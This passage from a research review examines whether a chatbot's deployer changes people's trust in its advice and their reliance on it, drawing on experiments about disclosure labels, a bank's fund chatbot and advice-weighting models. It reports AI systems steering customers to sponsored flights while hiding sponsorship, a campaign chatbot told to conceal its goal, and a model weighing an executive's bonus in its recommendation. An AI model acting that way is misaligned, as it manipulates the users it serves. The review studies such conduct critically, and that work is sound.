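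The transcripts showed the same pattern as the ratings. Liu and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.5, score how far each message agreed with the chatbot's position, without knowing which label the writer had seen. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position at the same pace under both labels, with equivalence established within a narrower limit of 0.20 standard deviations. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, 4 to the American model and 6 to the Chinese one. Inattention to the labels can't explain these results, because the researchers excluded 40 people who failed to recall the model's name or country.

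However, the label described the chatbot's developer, and participants never learned who was running it. China also had no obvious stake in either topic. Participants might have resisted a Chinese chatbot more if it had argued about Taiwan or trade tariffs. By contrast, *The Domestic AI Advantage* found that consumers preferred domestic content, but they were deciding whether to use it at all, while participants in the debate had to finish all three rounds before continuing the survey.

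### Warnings that did weaken a chatbot

Political loyalty had a larger effect than nationality. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject (for example, that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen). Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind using truthful arguments.

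Some participants read nothing before the conversation, and some read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both groups also saw a photograph of Altman beside a politician from the party they opposed.

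On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no warning, 0.93 among those who had read about the training data, and 0.86 among those who had also read about Altman. The warning that included Altman removed 28% of the chatbot's effect, with a 95% interval of 16% to 40%. It also reduced the share of people who abandoned the belief altogether from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general caution had no measurable effect.

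These figures show that people can discount a chatbot because of its perceived political position, but they are weaker evidence that people discount it because of the organisation behind it. All participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and most of the drop appeared when the warning mentioned only the training data. Adding the politics of OpenAI's chief executive made a further difference of 0.07 points, less than the sampling error. Because the chatbot was arguing for the economists' consensus, the warning also helped people keep a mistaken belief.

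Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found an even larger effect when they disclosed a deployer's intentions. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All of them read that it came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the deployer was the same for every group. One group saw nothing more, and a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its goal.

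Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with the AI label. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences under 3.7 points as negligible, and the label's effect was well within that limit. Its small effect is unsurprising, because about 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. With the instructions disclosed, support rose by only 6.3 points, which was 6.8 points less than with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

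People who read the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, by about a third of a point each. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. They disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so it isn't clear which mattered most. An order to hide one's purpose is damning on its own, so a deployer with less embarrassing instructions might lose less influence by publishing them.

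The warnings that worked told people which way the chatbot would push them, unlike the general caution about bias and the AI label, which had no measurable effect in these conversations. The fund experiment fits this pattern, because investors learned that the bank had an interest but not which choice would serve it. The debate with the Chinese chatbot also fits, because knowing it was Chinese gave people no clue about its view of social media. The sponsored books fit less well. Their labels identified exactly what the chatbot was promoting, but the effect was small at best, perhaps because a sponsored book can still be good.

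The results could also differ because of what the experiments measured. Both warnings that clearly worked changed opinions, while neither experiment that measured choices found a significant effect. There are too few experiments to separate the effect of the kind of warning from the effect of measuring opinions or choices. A version of the fund experiment in which investors read the bank chatbot's instructions before choosing would show whether a specific warning changes what people do with their money as well as what they think.

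### Whether people ask in the first place

All the chatbot conversations in these experiments were compulsory. Greubel and colleagues required investors to send at least one message, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds. The results therefore show how much a chatbot influences people once they are talking to it. Someone who distrusts a bank or a foreign company might never open its chatbot, and these experiments can't detect that.

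*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) treats asking for advice and following it as separate decisions. In its experiment, 69 participants did a judge-advisor task about a city's services, with advice from an "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert. The two AI labels roughly identify a deployer, because an enterprise AI belongs to an employer and a personal AI is chosen by the user. When both AIs gave advice, participants used both and gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. When consulting the personal AI took an extra step, some participants didn't try to consult it, and others tried but failed. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference for one label.

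Liu and Sinchaisri also worked out how an adviser with its own goal should respond to people who seek a second opinion. Suppose a bank wants a customer to save £120 a month in its product, while the customer's own chatbot would suggest £100. If the customer simply averages the two, the bank can get its way by recommending £140. But a customer who doesn't ask the chatbot will then save £140, more than the bank was aiming for. The bank has to settle on one figure without knowing which customer it is dealing with, and its average squared miss, when it picks the best figure it can, is:

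loss = p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × (target − second opinion)²

Here p is the chance that the customer asks the other chatbot, and t is the weight of that chatbot's advice relative to everything else the customer considers. With equal weights (t = 1) and a gap of £20, the typical miss, which is the square root of the loss, is about £3 if one customer in ten asks and about £7 if two in three do. It is zero if nobody asks or everybody does. The model assumes that customers take the bank's figure at face value, as most of Greubel and colleagues' investors seem to have done. On that assumption, a second opinion leaves a self-interested deployer worse off only when it can't predict who will seek one.

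## Why might stated trust and behaviour respond differently to the deployer?

A deployer's name seems to change what people say about an AI system more than whether they follow its advice. Nobody has confirmed this by measuring both trust and reliance for the same deployers. If the difference is real, the best-supported explanation is that people's opinion of an adviser has little effect on how they judge its advice. But most of the evidence for this comes from comparisons of AI and human advisers, and several other explanations fit the experiments on deployers about as well.

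### Is there a gap to explain?

The evidence that stated trust and behaviour respond differently comes from comparing unrelated studies. Americans said they trusted a sheriff's office with AI more than the FBI, while investors followed a bank's chatbot about as often as a neutral one. The two studies also differed in their samples, years, stakes and named deployers, and any of these could explain why the deployer mattered in only one of them. Perhaps people have stronger feelings about the FBI than about an imaginary bank, and would act on those feelings too.

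The fund experiment can't show a gap between stated trust and behaviour by itself, because Greubel and colleagues didn't ask investors how much they trusted the bank. The debate with a "Chinese" or "American" chatbot provides more relevant evidence, since trust and persuasion were measured in the same people. The Chinese label lowered one kind of trust and had no significant effect on persuasion. However, finding that only one effect is significant doesn't establish that the two differ, and the ranges consistent with the data overlap. The persuasion measure also captured changes in opinion, not reliance.

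To establish a gap, a single study would have to assign deployers' names at random, keep the advice identical, and record both stated trust and a choice with consequences. It would then have to test the difference between the two effects:

gap = effect on trust − effect on reliance

To compare the deployer's effect on stated trust with its effect on reliance, a study has to standardise both effects so that they are in the same units. If trust and reliance are unrelated within each group, a study of two deployers needs about 1,600 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects.

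Even then, measurement noise could create an apparent gap between trust and reliance. Suppose the deployer's name shifts both by 0.25 standard deviations. If 90% of the variation in trust questionnaire scores reflects real differences, but only 40% of the variation in a single choice does, the measured effects will be about 0.24 and 0.16. Measuring several choices per person would reduce this problem. Question order also matters, because asking about trust first draws attention to the deployer, while asking afterwards lets people adjust their ratings to fit what they have just done. Researchers could randomise the order, or measure trust and reliance in separate groups.

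Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) found a gap between two attitudes, support for AI and trust in it, though researchers sometimes cite the finding as evidence of a gap between trust and behaviour. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, they asked 1,008 US citizens to rate, on five-point scales, whether they supported and whether they trusted hypothetical AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. Support exceeded trust by about 5% of the scale, with the largest gap for police surveillance (5.9%) and the smallest for social media (4.5%). *Beyond the machine*, a later article on public trust, describes the paradox as a willingness to adopt or use AI despite limited trust, but Kreps and colleagues did not record whether anyone used AI.

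The gap between support and trust is also a difference in their overall levels, so both could still respond to the deployer in the same way. People could support every system slightly more than they trust it, and still rate a system lower by the same amount on both questions when the FBI deploys it. Kreps and colleagues varied whether government agencies, private industry or users regulated the technology. This changed average support and trust by less than 0.04 points out of five, whereas raising accuracy from 85% to 99% added almost 0.4 points to each. But a regulator oversees the technology rather than deploying it, so this result doesn't show how the deployer affects support or trust.

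Kreps and colleagues also looked for beliefs that might explain why people support a technology more than they trust it, such as a fear of missing out and a hope that later versions will be safer. These beliefs were related to trust almost as they were to support. They may help explain why people like or dislike a technology, but they don't explain the gap between support and trust.

### Judging the advice apart from the adviser

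People may assess an argument separately from the person or machine making it, and let only the argument change their minds. Aydin and Malle tested this in *Dissociated Responses to AI* (2024) with two legal dilemmas, whether to grant a prisoner parole and whether to accept an insanity plea. In their first experiment, 196 people rated each case from 0 to 100, read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated the case again.

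In the parole case, arguments in favour raised support by 5.1 points and arguments against lowered it by 8.9. In the insanity case, they raised it by 8.8 points and lowered it by 7.3. The AI and the human persuaded people about equally, but people approved less of the AI. In the parole case, average approval was 54.1 for the AI and 62.0 for the human, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the insanity case, it was 49.1 for the AI and 59.0 for the human.

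In the second experiment, 211 people compared the advisers directly, with a human and an AI arguing opposite sides of one case. The two advisers were again about equally persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated their trust in the AI's competence and reliability at 3.14, slightly below the human's 3.47. The gap was much larger for moral trust, which covers qualities such as integrity and benevolence, with the AI rated 2.54 and the human 3.48. Neither kind of trust predicted how far people changed their minds, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.03.

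We would expect this pattern if naming a self-interested deployer damaged an AI's moral standing without making its advice less persuasive. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study consistent with this, in which chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether people took them for a machine or a person. But neither that study nor Aydin and Malle's named a deployer, and Aydin and Malle's participants only had to say what a court should do.

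In the first study in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 189 people in the UK read advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. The advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the two were about equally persuasive. This could mean that people weigh arguments carefully on their merits, but Landes, Francis and Everett found something less reassuring.

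In the second study, 490 people first talked to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give either useful advice or useless advice that sounded helpful. When one person asked about lazy teammates, the useless version suggested holding "daily interpretive dance sessions". After two such exchanges, people rated the useless version's advice about 71 points lower than the useful version's on a 100-point scale. Yet when both versions later gave the same sensible advice about a dilemma, the researchers found no significant difference in how much it influenced people.

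The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a recommendation to take the selfish option. A recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma moved people about 7 points towards that option, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops might become sentient, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues concluded that people defer to a recommendation unless something in it is obviously wrong. However, the neutral summary repeated both prices, so it still contained the main reason to sell online.

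Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean employees either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for a hypothetical pension balance. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final portfolios. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect, which supports the finding about reasons.

If people judge advice separately from its source, changing the deployer should change how much they say they trust the AI but not how much they rely on it, even when they are thinking about the deployer. Reliance should also change when the advice contains nothing to evaluate, such as "choose fund B" with no explanation, because people then have only the source to judge. An experiment could test this by varying both the deployer's name and whether the advice includes an explanation.

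### Responding to the machine and not its owner

A customer may know that a bank runs a chatbot and still not think about the bank while using it. Researchers use the term "source orientation" for whom or what people feel they are dealing with. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people feel they are dealing with a computer or with someone behind it.

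In their first experiment, Sundar and Nass gave every participant the same interaction with a computer. They told some participants that they were dealing with the computer, and others that they were dealing with the programmers who wrote its software. If people normally have a programmer in mind when they use a computer, both groups should react the same way. Their reactions differed, and they differed again in a second experiment that replaced the programmer with a hypothetical "networker". Sundar and Nass concluded that people treat the computer itself as the source. In later interviews, most users of customer-service chatbots likewise described the other party as a robot, a program or a computer.

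The two experiments also count against a simple version of this explanation. Mentioning a programmer changed people's reactions, so the person or organisation behind a machine can matter once people think of it. Investors in the fund experiment knew that their bank provided the chatbot but followed its advice anyway. The explanation fits their behaviour only if they stopped thinking about the bank during the conversation.

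*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that many users, when asked who was responsible for manipulative behaviour by chatbots, named the company that had created or deployed the system. In a scenario about a chatbot that hid its reasoning, 13 people blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. People blamed the model or the user more often when they had not noticed the manipulation or thought it normal. However, the question itself may have brought the company to mind, so these answers don't show whether people were thinking about it while they chatted.

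The effects of warnings about ChatGPT's political bias fit this explanation well. A warning about the model's training data made ChatGPT less persuasive, and adding facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive made little further difference. People may have taken the training data into account but ignored the chief executive's politics. But those facts may also have added little because people already knew from the first warning which way ChatGPT leaned.

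Reminders would distinguish between these explanations. If people forget who owns the AI, putting the bank's name above every message should reduce reliance, even if the reminder doesn't mention what the bank wants. If people remember the bank but judge the AI's advice separately, the reminders should have no effect.

### Believing a label without applying it

Before a disclosure can change behaviour, people have to notice it, believe it, work out what it implies for the advice in front of them, and adjust how much they rely on that advice. Most experimenters check only whether people noticed or believed the disclosure, but it may fail at the later steps.

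Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled the message as written by an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Among those who saw a label, 92% believed it. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels had no significant effect on this increase.

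The study was large enough to rule out a substantial effect. In the preprint, Gallegos and colleagues reported a difference of 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the limit of that interval, the AI label removed less than a fifth of the messages' influence. The comparison with the human label is less clear. Among people who believed their label, messages attributed to AI were 1.82 points less persuasive than those attributed to a human (interval −3.74 to 0.10).

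Other researchers have found larger penalties. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of such experiments, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people rated an AI author as less competent but valued its advice just as much and were equally willing to use it, which resembles what Aydin and Malle found.

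The results of Gallegos and colleagues are limited evidence for this explanation, because the label "expert AI model" gave people no obvious reason to discount a message about college sports. The labels on sponsored books are better evidence, because they did give readers a reason to be wary and still had little effect.

If investors don't work out what a disclosure implies, telling them which fund pays the bank should reduce their reliance more than repeating the bank's name. Researchers could check whether investors understand the disclosure by asking which fund the bank would like them to buy. Disclosing the campaign chatbot's instructions came close to testing this explanation, and it roughly halved the chatbot's influence on opinions. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge arguments entirely apart from their source.

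### Choosing a chatbot and deciding what to tell it

The deployer might affect whether people open a chatbot and what they type into it, but have little effect on what they do with the answer. If so, experiments that require everyone to chat would miss most of the deployer's influence.

Interviews in Shanghai suggest how this could work. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users between January and March 2025 for *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools such as DeepSeek and Doubao to American ones such as ChatGPT, but they seldom gave technical reasons. Some wanted their data to stay in China, where one office worker felt able to seek legal protection if something went wrong. A teacher chose Doubao for lesson materials partly out of pride in a Chinese product.

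But several people switched between systems depending on what they wanted to say. A graduate student normally used DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass data to the US government. The student trusted ChatGPT more with complaints about the university, because the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer found that Chinese systems gave stock answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms. Many interviewees said they asked Chinese and foreign systems different kinds of questions.

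These users cared a lot about who might see their words. A survey question about whether they trust Chinese AI more than American AI wouldn't capture this, since the student's answer depends on the topic. The sample was small and entirely from Shanghai, and Qu and Wang recorded what people said they did rather than what they typed. The companies that develop these chatbots also run them, so the interviews can't show whether users were responding to the developer or the deployer.

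*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports experimental evidence that a label can change what people ask. People who believed they were chatting with an AI turned to it more often for answers to subjective personal questions than people who believed they were chatting with a human. The experiment compared an AI with a person, so changing the deployer might not have the same effect.

Experiments that require people to talk to a chatbot could miss much of the deployer's effect. Suppose 60 in 100 customers would open a neutral chatbot, 40 in 100 would open their bank's, and half of those who open either one follow its advice. The neutral chatbot then influences 30 customers and the bank's influences 20, a third fewer. If an experimenter made all 100 customers use the same chatbot, either one would influence 50, and the deployer would appear not to matter.

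Records from a real service could mislead in the opposite direction. If the wariest customers never open the bank's chatbot, those who do may follow its advice more often than the average customer would. Customers may also hide their debts from a bank that could refuse them a loan, and then follow advice that doesn't suit their circumstances.

Researchers could test this explanation by letting a random half of participants choose whether to use the chatbot and requiring the other half to use it. The deployer's name should affect how many people in the first group open the chatbot and how much they reveal, but should make little difference to how often people in the second group follow the same advice.

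### Weak labels and small stakes

People might respond to the deployer in real life but ignore it in experiments like the one on funds, where the bank was imaginary and a bad choice cost a few pence.

Weak labels can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese label in the debate experiment changed trust without measurably changing persuasion. Low stakes are harder to rule out. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis which found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but considered AI advice equally valid when they only evaluated it as bystanders. People were also more receptive to AI when the stakes were low.

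In the meta-analysis, the source mattered more when people had to act, which challenges the idea that the source affects attitudes but not behaviour. This also casts doubt on how far Aydin and Malle's results extend. Their participants were bystanders to a court case, and might not have found the sources equally persuasive if they had to live with the decision. The fund experiment is a counterexample, since investors had to act and followed chatbots more than human advisers, but they had very little to lose.

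People may judge advice apart from its source, or small stakes may be hiding the deployer's effect. Raising the stakes would help distinguish these explanations. Aydin and Malle drew on an older theory of persuasion in which people either think through an argument or rely on shortcuts, such as their feelings about the source. Under that theory, people with more to lose should think harder about the argument, so the deployer's name should matter less. If small stakes are hiding the deployer's effect, the name should matter more as the stakes rise. An experiment could give the same fund advice under the names of two real banks with different reputations, and randomly set the cost of a bad choice at 10 pence or £50.

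## Does public deference track how trustworthy the deployer is?

People follow an AI less once they learn that it is often wrong, but learning who runs it seldom has the same effect. Nobody has compared reliance on real deployers whose trustworthiness is known to differ, so the evidence is indirect. Some studies compare people's behaviour with an ideal user's, and in some experiments researchers deliberately made an AI good or bad. Most of these experiments measure reliance rather than strict deference, because the researchers did not record whether participants checked the advice.

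### Matching trust to trustworthiness

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of how people use automated systems, Lee and See (2004) called trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. By that definition, a person who distrusts every AI is no better calibrated than one who trusts them all. People who trust a system too much will misuse it, and people who trust it too little will leave a useful tool unused.

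Two other terms from the review are useful for studying deployers. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose one bank's assistant gives sound advice nine times in ten and another's six times in ten. A customer who follows both three times in four has about the right level of trust on average, but no resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A customer with specific trust might believe a bank's chatbot about opening hours but not about loans.

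Lee and See wrote mainly about machines, such as autopilots, whose owners wanted them to work well. A deployer's conflict of interest is another reason for caution, because even a highly capable AI may give advice that serves someone other than the user.

### How much weight should advice get?

A simple model shows how much a careful user should adjust. Suppose a customer wants to estimate a number, such as how much to save each month. The customer's own estimate is right on average, and its error has variance V. The AI's error has variance A. The deployer may also have tilted the advice up or down to suit itself. The customer doesn't know which way, so from the customer's point of view the tilt averages zero and has variance B. If the three are independent and the customer puts weight w on the advice, then:

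expected squared error = (1 − w)² × V + w² × (A + B)

A larger w reduces the first term and increases the second. The error is smallest where the derivative is zero, that is, where −2(1 − w)V + 2w(A + B) = 0. Solving for w gives the best weight:

w = V / (V + A + B)

This w is the weight of advice from the judge-advisor task, so researchers can compare it directly with what people do. The table uses V = 100 and A = 25, so the customer's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5.

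| Situation | Weight on advice | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 100 |
| Advice from an unbiased deployer | 0.8 | 20 |
| Bias of unknown direction (B = 75), customer adjusts | 0.5 | 50 |
| The same bias, customer does not adjust | 0.8 | 68 |
| The same bias, but customer knows it and corrects for it | 0.8 | 20 |

A customer who ignores the bias does worse than one who adjusts for it, but much better than one who gets no advice. With these numbers, taking the advice without adjusting is worse than getting none only when B exceeds 125. That corresponds to a typical bias of more than 11, slightly larger than the customer's own typical error.

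The last row of the table matters most for disclosure. Suppose the customer knows that the deployer has shifted the advice by 8.7, but not in which direction. The variance B is then about 75 and the best weight is 0.5. If the customer learns that the shift was upwards, they should subtract 8.7 and return the weight to 0.8. Customers should therefore rely less on the advice when they have only vague information about a conflict of interest, but if they know the exact shift, they can correct for it and keep using the advice.

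Correcting for a deployer's bias works only if the bias stays the same, and a deployer that expects customers to subtract 8.7 can add more. Economists study this problem with Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, which *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) applied to language models. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a free message about it that the other person cannot verify. Suppose all numbers are equally likely, losses grow with the square of the error, and both sides know that the adviser wants an answer 0.1 above the truth. The adviser can then credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3, because the other person would not believe a more precise message. Even someone who knows a strategic adviser's bias can therefore recover only part of the information.

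### Is the deployer's name informative?

A deployer's name justifies a different weight only if it is evidence about A or B. The best evidence that a name can be informative in this way comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 language models as booking assistants for a travel company. The company's instructions encouraged the assistant to favour airlines that paid the company commission, but left the decision to the model. The assistant had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

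Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In a second experiment, customers asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and in about 65% of those cases on average, they didn't mention that it was sponsored. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so a customer who checked those facts would have found nothing wrong.

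The deployer's instructions made a large difference to most models, which recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to serve only the customer than when told to serve only the company. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often than before under almost every instruction, including the one to put the customer first, and Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often under every instruction. The bias therefore depends on both the deployer and the model, so someone who knows that a travel company runs a chatbot would also need to know which model it uses to predict its behaviour.

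A model's recommendations also depend on the customer. Models recommended the more expensive flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poor. One customer's good experience is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will serve another.

Wu and colleagues gave every model the same kind of sponsor, so they can't show how many real companies write such instructions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and differed widely, so the percentages may not apply to their successors. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found that a model's recommendations can also be biased by the incentives of the person it reports to. In one trial, a model worked out in its reasoning that ending a research programme would lift quarterly income above the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. The study found that models can openly treat such a bonus as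 a business reason, when they should set it aside.

A customer who wanted to estimate B for a particular travel site would have almost no information to use. According to *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel chatbots, companies rely on a standard disclosure banner, internal rules that outsiders can't inspect, and tests that compare versions of a chatbot by how many people book. Those tests count a booking at a poorly matched hotel that pays a high commission the same as a booking at a better match. *TourMart* found no public measure of how far any given chatbot steers its users away from what suits them.

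Nationality is also a partial signal, though it usually describes the developer and not the deployer. *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports an audit in which GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Grok and the French model Mistral each rated six world leaders thousands of times in four policy areas. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, and ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese. But DeepSeek consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, very favourably, contrary to the stated views of its parent company's head.

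The audit supports distrust on specific topics. Someone who asks DeepSeek about Chinese politics, particularly in Chinese, has reason to expect a bias in a known direction and can correct for it. The ratings give no reason to expect bias in advice about mortgages. So the Americans who debated social media with a chatbot presented as Chinese, and changed their views as much as those who debated one presented as American, were not obviously making a mistake.

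### The bank's chatbot against the benchmark

The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues comes closest to a test of the model, because each investor had one right answer and it was unknown which fund the bank had an interest in promoting. Compared with no advice, the bank's chatbot raised the share of good choices by 26.3 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 28.5 points when it promoted the worse one. By these figures, investors followed bad advice at least as readily as good advice.

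The comparison changes if we divide each effect by the largest effect possible. Without advice, 36.3% of investors chose the wrong fund, so good advice could improve the result by at most 36.3 points, and it achieved 72% of that. Bad advice could worsen the result by up to 63.7 points, and it achieved 45% of that. By this measure, investors seem to have resisted bad advice more than good advice.

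The two readings differ because their percentages are shares of different groups. The 72% is a share of investors who would have chosen wrongly on their own, and the 45% is a share of those who would have chosen well. About four in five of the first group had put 66 units or less into the fund, and about four in five of the second had put in more. The table separates them, with the last two columns calculated from the published shares.

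| Amount invested | Chose well unaided | With good advice | With bad advice | Share of possible gain | Share of possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All investors | 63.7% | 90.0% | 35.2% | 72% | 45% |
| 66 units or less | 28.1% | 85.6% | 18.9% | 80% | 33% |
| 67 units or more | 87.7% | 93.3% | 47.9% | 46% | 45% |

Among larger investors, the two shares are almost the same, although the 46% is imprecise because it rests on a difference of only 5.6 points. Much of the overall gap between 72% and 45% therefore comes from the smaller investors, who were easy to move towards the fund that suited them. They may have had less confidence in their own choice, so the gap is weak evidence that individual investors could tell good advice from bad.

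Whether investors relied on the chatbot too much depends on how well they chose without it. The researchers drew the promoted fund at random, so the advice was right about half the time. Only 28% of smaller investors chose well on their own. With a chatbot that promoted each fund equally often, about 52% would, a large improvement. For larger investors, the share would fall from 88% to about 71%. Across all investors, the gains and losses nearly cancel, at 63% with the bank's chatbot and 64% without it. Relying heavily on the bank therefore hurt mainly people who didn't need the advice. They could not have known this, because they saw neither the random draw nor other investors' results.

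The model also predicts that investors will give the bank's chatbot less weight than the neutral one because of the bank's known interest. In the worked example, the bias cut the weight by three-eighths. A cut of that size would have reduced the chatbot's total influence from about 53 points to 33. Investors' choices between two funds need not scale exactly like numerical estimates, but the data are consistent with a drop of at most about 7 points.

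Greater confidence in a bank's ability would lower A and offset part of that cut. But in the worked example A is 25 and cannot fall below zero, so lowering it could cancel a B of at most 25.

Investors were slightly less satisfied when the chatbot gave bad advice, though most still took it. Those with the bank's chatbot rated their satisfaction at 3.98 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.76 when it promoted the worse one. The gap was similar for the neutral chatbot, with ratings of 4.08 and 3.75.

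The American policing experiment also tests whether people respond to the deployer's ability. An agency without the expertise to use a tool should make more errors with it. If this doubled A from 25 to 50, the best weight on advice from an unbiased deployer would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. Respondents' trust and support hardly changed when the agency admitted that it lacked the expertise. Because respondents were stating attitudes rather than weighing advice, the model predicts only that their trust and support should fall, not by how much. However, the agency gave no error rate, and people in the British visa experiment did respond when given one.

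### Learning how accurate an AI is

Two sets of experiments tested this more directly by giving people AI advisers of known quality. The first, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants earned money for picking out the real one. After guessing in five such cases, they saw GPT-4's guess for each and could switch to it. The researchers selected cases so that GPT-4 was right in one, two or three of the five. Only some participants learned this accuracy rate.

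A participant should switch to the AI's answer if the AI is more likely to be right than they are, but one who doesn't know the AI's accuracy has to rely on what they expect it to be. For example, suppose a participant who is guessing blindly has a 33% chance of being right and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time. Switching looks wise, but if the AI's actual accuracy is 20%, it lowers their chance of being right.

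When participants didn't know that the worst adviser was right only 20% of the time, relying on it brought their success rate significantly below what they had achieved alone. When they knew, they relied on it less and the loss disappeared. The best adviser improved their results whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues attributed the harm to participants overestimating the weaker advisers. The disclosure that worked gave people a number they could compare with their own ability, whereas the investors in the fund experiment had no such number for the bank's interest.

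People can also learn from experience how accurate an AI is, but only if they soon find out whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In their third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table shows the share of students in the conversation groups who abandoned their correct answer.

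| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on the assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant at least as often as the always-right one, though the ten-point difference was not significant. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the two assistants persuaded 89% and 90% of students on the fifth question, which was one the student had been unsure about. Reliance in that experiment started high and stayed high, so students did not wait for evidence that the assistant was reliable before following it.

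In the same earlier experiment, students followed the always-wrong assistant as often as the always-right one, even though they had some idea that it was worse. When asked how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-wrong assistant 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0.

Calibrated trust has a drawback. Those students had good reason to trust an assistant with a perfect record, and its advice led 67% of them to abandon a correct answer they were nearly certain of. A deployer could exploit this by giving excellent advice on everyday questions and steering customers only when they choose a loan. Trust based on the overall record would then be too high, which is why Lee and See's specificity matters as well as resolution.

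Students also couldn't tell why an assistant was wrong. Jones and colleagues had instructed it to argue for false answers that it could have avoided. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment rated honest error almost as likely an explanation as deliberate instruction (5.7 versus 5.9 out of 7). In the model's terms, they could see that A + B was large but not how much of it was B. That makes it hard to decide what to do next, because an incompetent adviser may be wrong about anything, whereas one with an agenda may be reliable wherever its owner has nothing to gain.

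Feedback outside the laboratory is usually slower and less clear. Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants, who followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's. Seeing interim investment results weakened this preference because the results distracted people from the quality of the recommendations. In the bank experiment, the worse fund paid about 2% less than the better one for someone who invested all 100 units, a difference far smaller than the index's movement in each period. A customer could therefore see their balance grow for years without noticing that the bank had sold them the worse fund.

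### When ignoring the deployer is reasonable

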